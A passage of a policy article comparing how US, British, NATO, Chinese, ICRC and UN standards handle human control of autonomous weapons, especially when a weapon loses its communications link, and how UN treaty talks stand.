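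The objection to a broad definition is that almost everything in a modern headquarters affects targeting. A weather forecast changes which sensor the staff use, and an ammunition spreadsheet changes which battery fires. Three senior officials could not review every such program twice, and trying to do so would leave them less time for the weapons that can kill people without further approval.

In Just Security, Noah Tan favors updating the existing definitions rather than overhauling them. Small changes could settle several questions that the article's examples raise. The directive could state how long an operator's selection of a moving group remains valid, and whether drones may pursue members that scatter. It could also say how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an attack.

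The directive's current wording may already cover some software. It uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of a weapon system, which includes the weapon and its related equipment. A program that sends fire orders straight to a launcher could plausibly count as related equipment, but one that writes a report for an analyst could not. Clarifying this boundary would subject the software most directly involved in firing to senior review without requiring that review for routine software.

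The narrow approach is better suited to broken links, because the machine that carries the weapon has to act without its operator. A replacement for the 2012 clause could allow a cut-off weapon to attack only targets an operator has already selected, and only for a stated period, unless senior officials have approved more. Users of targeting software, by contrast, are usually still connected to it but lack the time or information to question it. A separate policy on data age, review time and records would address that problem more directly than a definition designed for weapons.

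### Allies, China, the Red Cross and the UN

Other governments and organisations use different words for the human role, and most do not mention a broken communications link. The Cove, a professional education website for Australian soldiers, compares the British and NATO standards. China, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and a UN group of government experts have set out their own positions.

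| Position | Main standard | Bearing on a severed link |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2024 | "Appropriate human oversight" | The phrase leaves the question open |
| NATO, 2021, revised 2024 | Appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | Indirect, through a principle that people can deactivate a misbehaving system |
| China, 2022 | Rejects "unacceptable" weapons with five features | Indirect, because one feature is that nobody can stop the weapon |
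| ICRC, 2021 | Bans on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest | Calls for supervision and timely deactivation |
| UN experts, 2023 | Limits on targets, duration, area and scale when necessary | Indirect, because such limits can work without a link |

The British standard comes from Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's rules for AI. A broader policy statement refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Oversight suggests that somebody is watching, which is impossible when the communications link is broken. But "context-appropriate" could be read to mean that limits set before launch are enough for, say, an undersea drone. British commanders could therefore reach much the same decisions as American ones, even though the British wording is stronger.

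NATO's principles resemble the American ones, which call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". When the link is down, only a mechanism aboard the weapon can do this. It can detect that a drone has left its area, but it may not detect that the drone is about to attack the wrong truck. Coalition members must also agree on details that the principles omit. If an American drone continues after losing its link and a British one turns back, a joint attack could lose half its aircraft even though everyone followed orders.

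China's 2022 paper for the UN talks describes unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout the task, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate, and able to learn and expand their own functions. If a weapon must have all five features, almost none would count as unacceptable. For example, the version of Russia's V2U without a modem seems impossible to recall after launch, but it does not appear to expand its own functions. China has made a clearer commitment on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use them.

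The ICRC recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for limits on time, area and scale, use only where civilians are absent, and human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. A strict reading of the supervision requirement would exclude any autonomous weapon that operators cannot communicate with after launch. A looser reading would accept a timer that disarms the weapon, an approach similar to the 1907 rule for drifting mines. The looser reading is easier for armed forces to accept, but a timer would not protect people the weapon endangers before the time runs out.

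The UN talks take place under a treaty on conventional weapons. In 2023 the experts agreed that states should limit an autonomous weapon's targets, duration, area and scale when necessary to comply with the law. These limits matter more when a link is down because they do not depend on an operator's signal. The experts did not say how strict the limits should be, and each state can decide for itself when they are necessary.

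States remain divided over a binding treaty. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement that Australia did not join, according to The Cove. That November, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN General Assembly committee, and five voted against it, including the United States and Russia. American governments have long preferred voluntary commitments, but Human Rights Watch notes that a US proposal for a code of conduct won little support in 2021.

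The expert group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a text that most others want. Any military that expects jamming would resist a requirement for a permanent human link, whereas a rule on expiry times would let a weapon that has lost contact finish a short attack. Governments would still have to agree on how many minutes to allow, and inspectors would struggle to check a limit that exists only in software.
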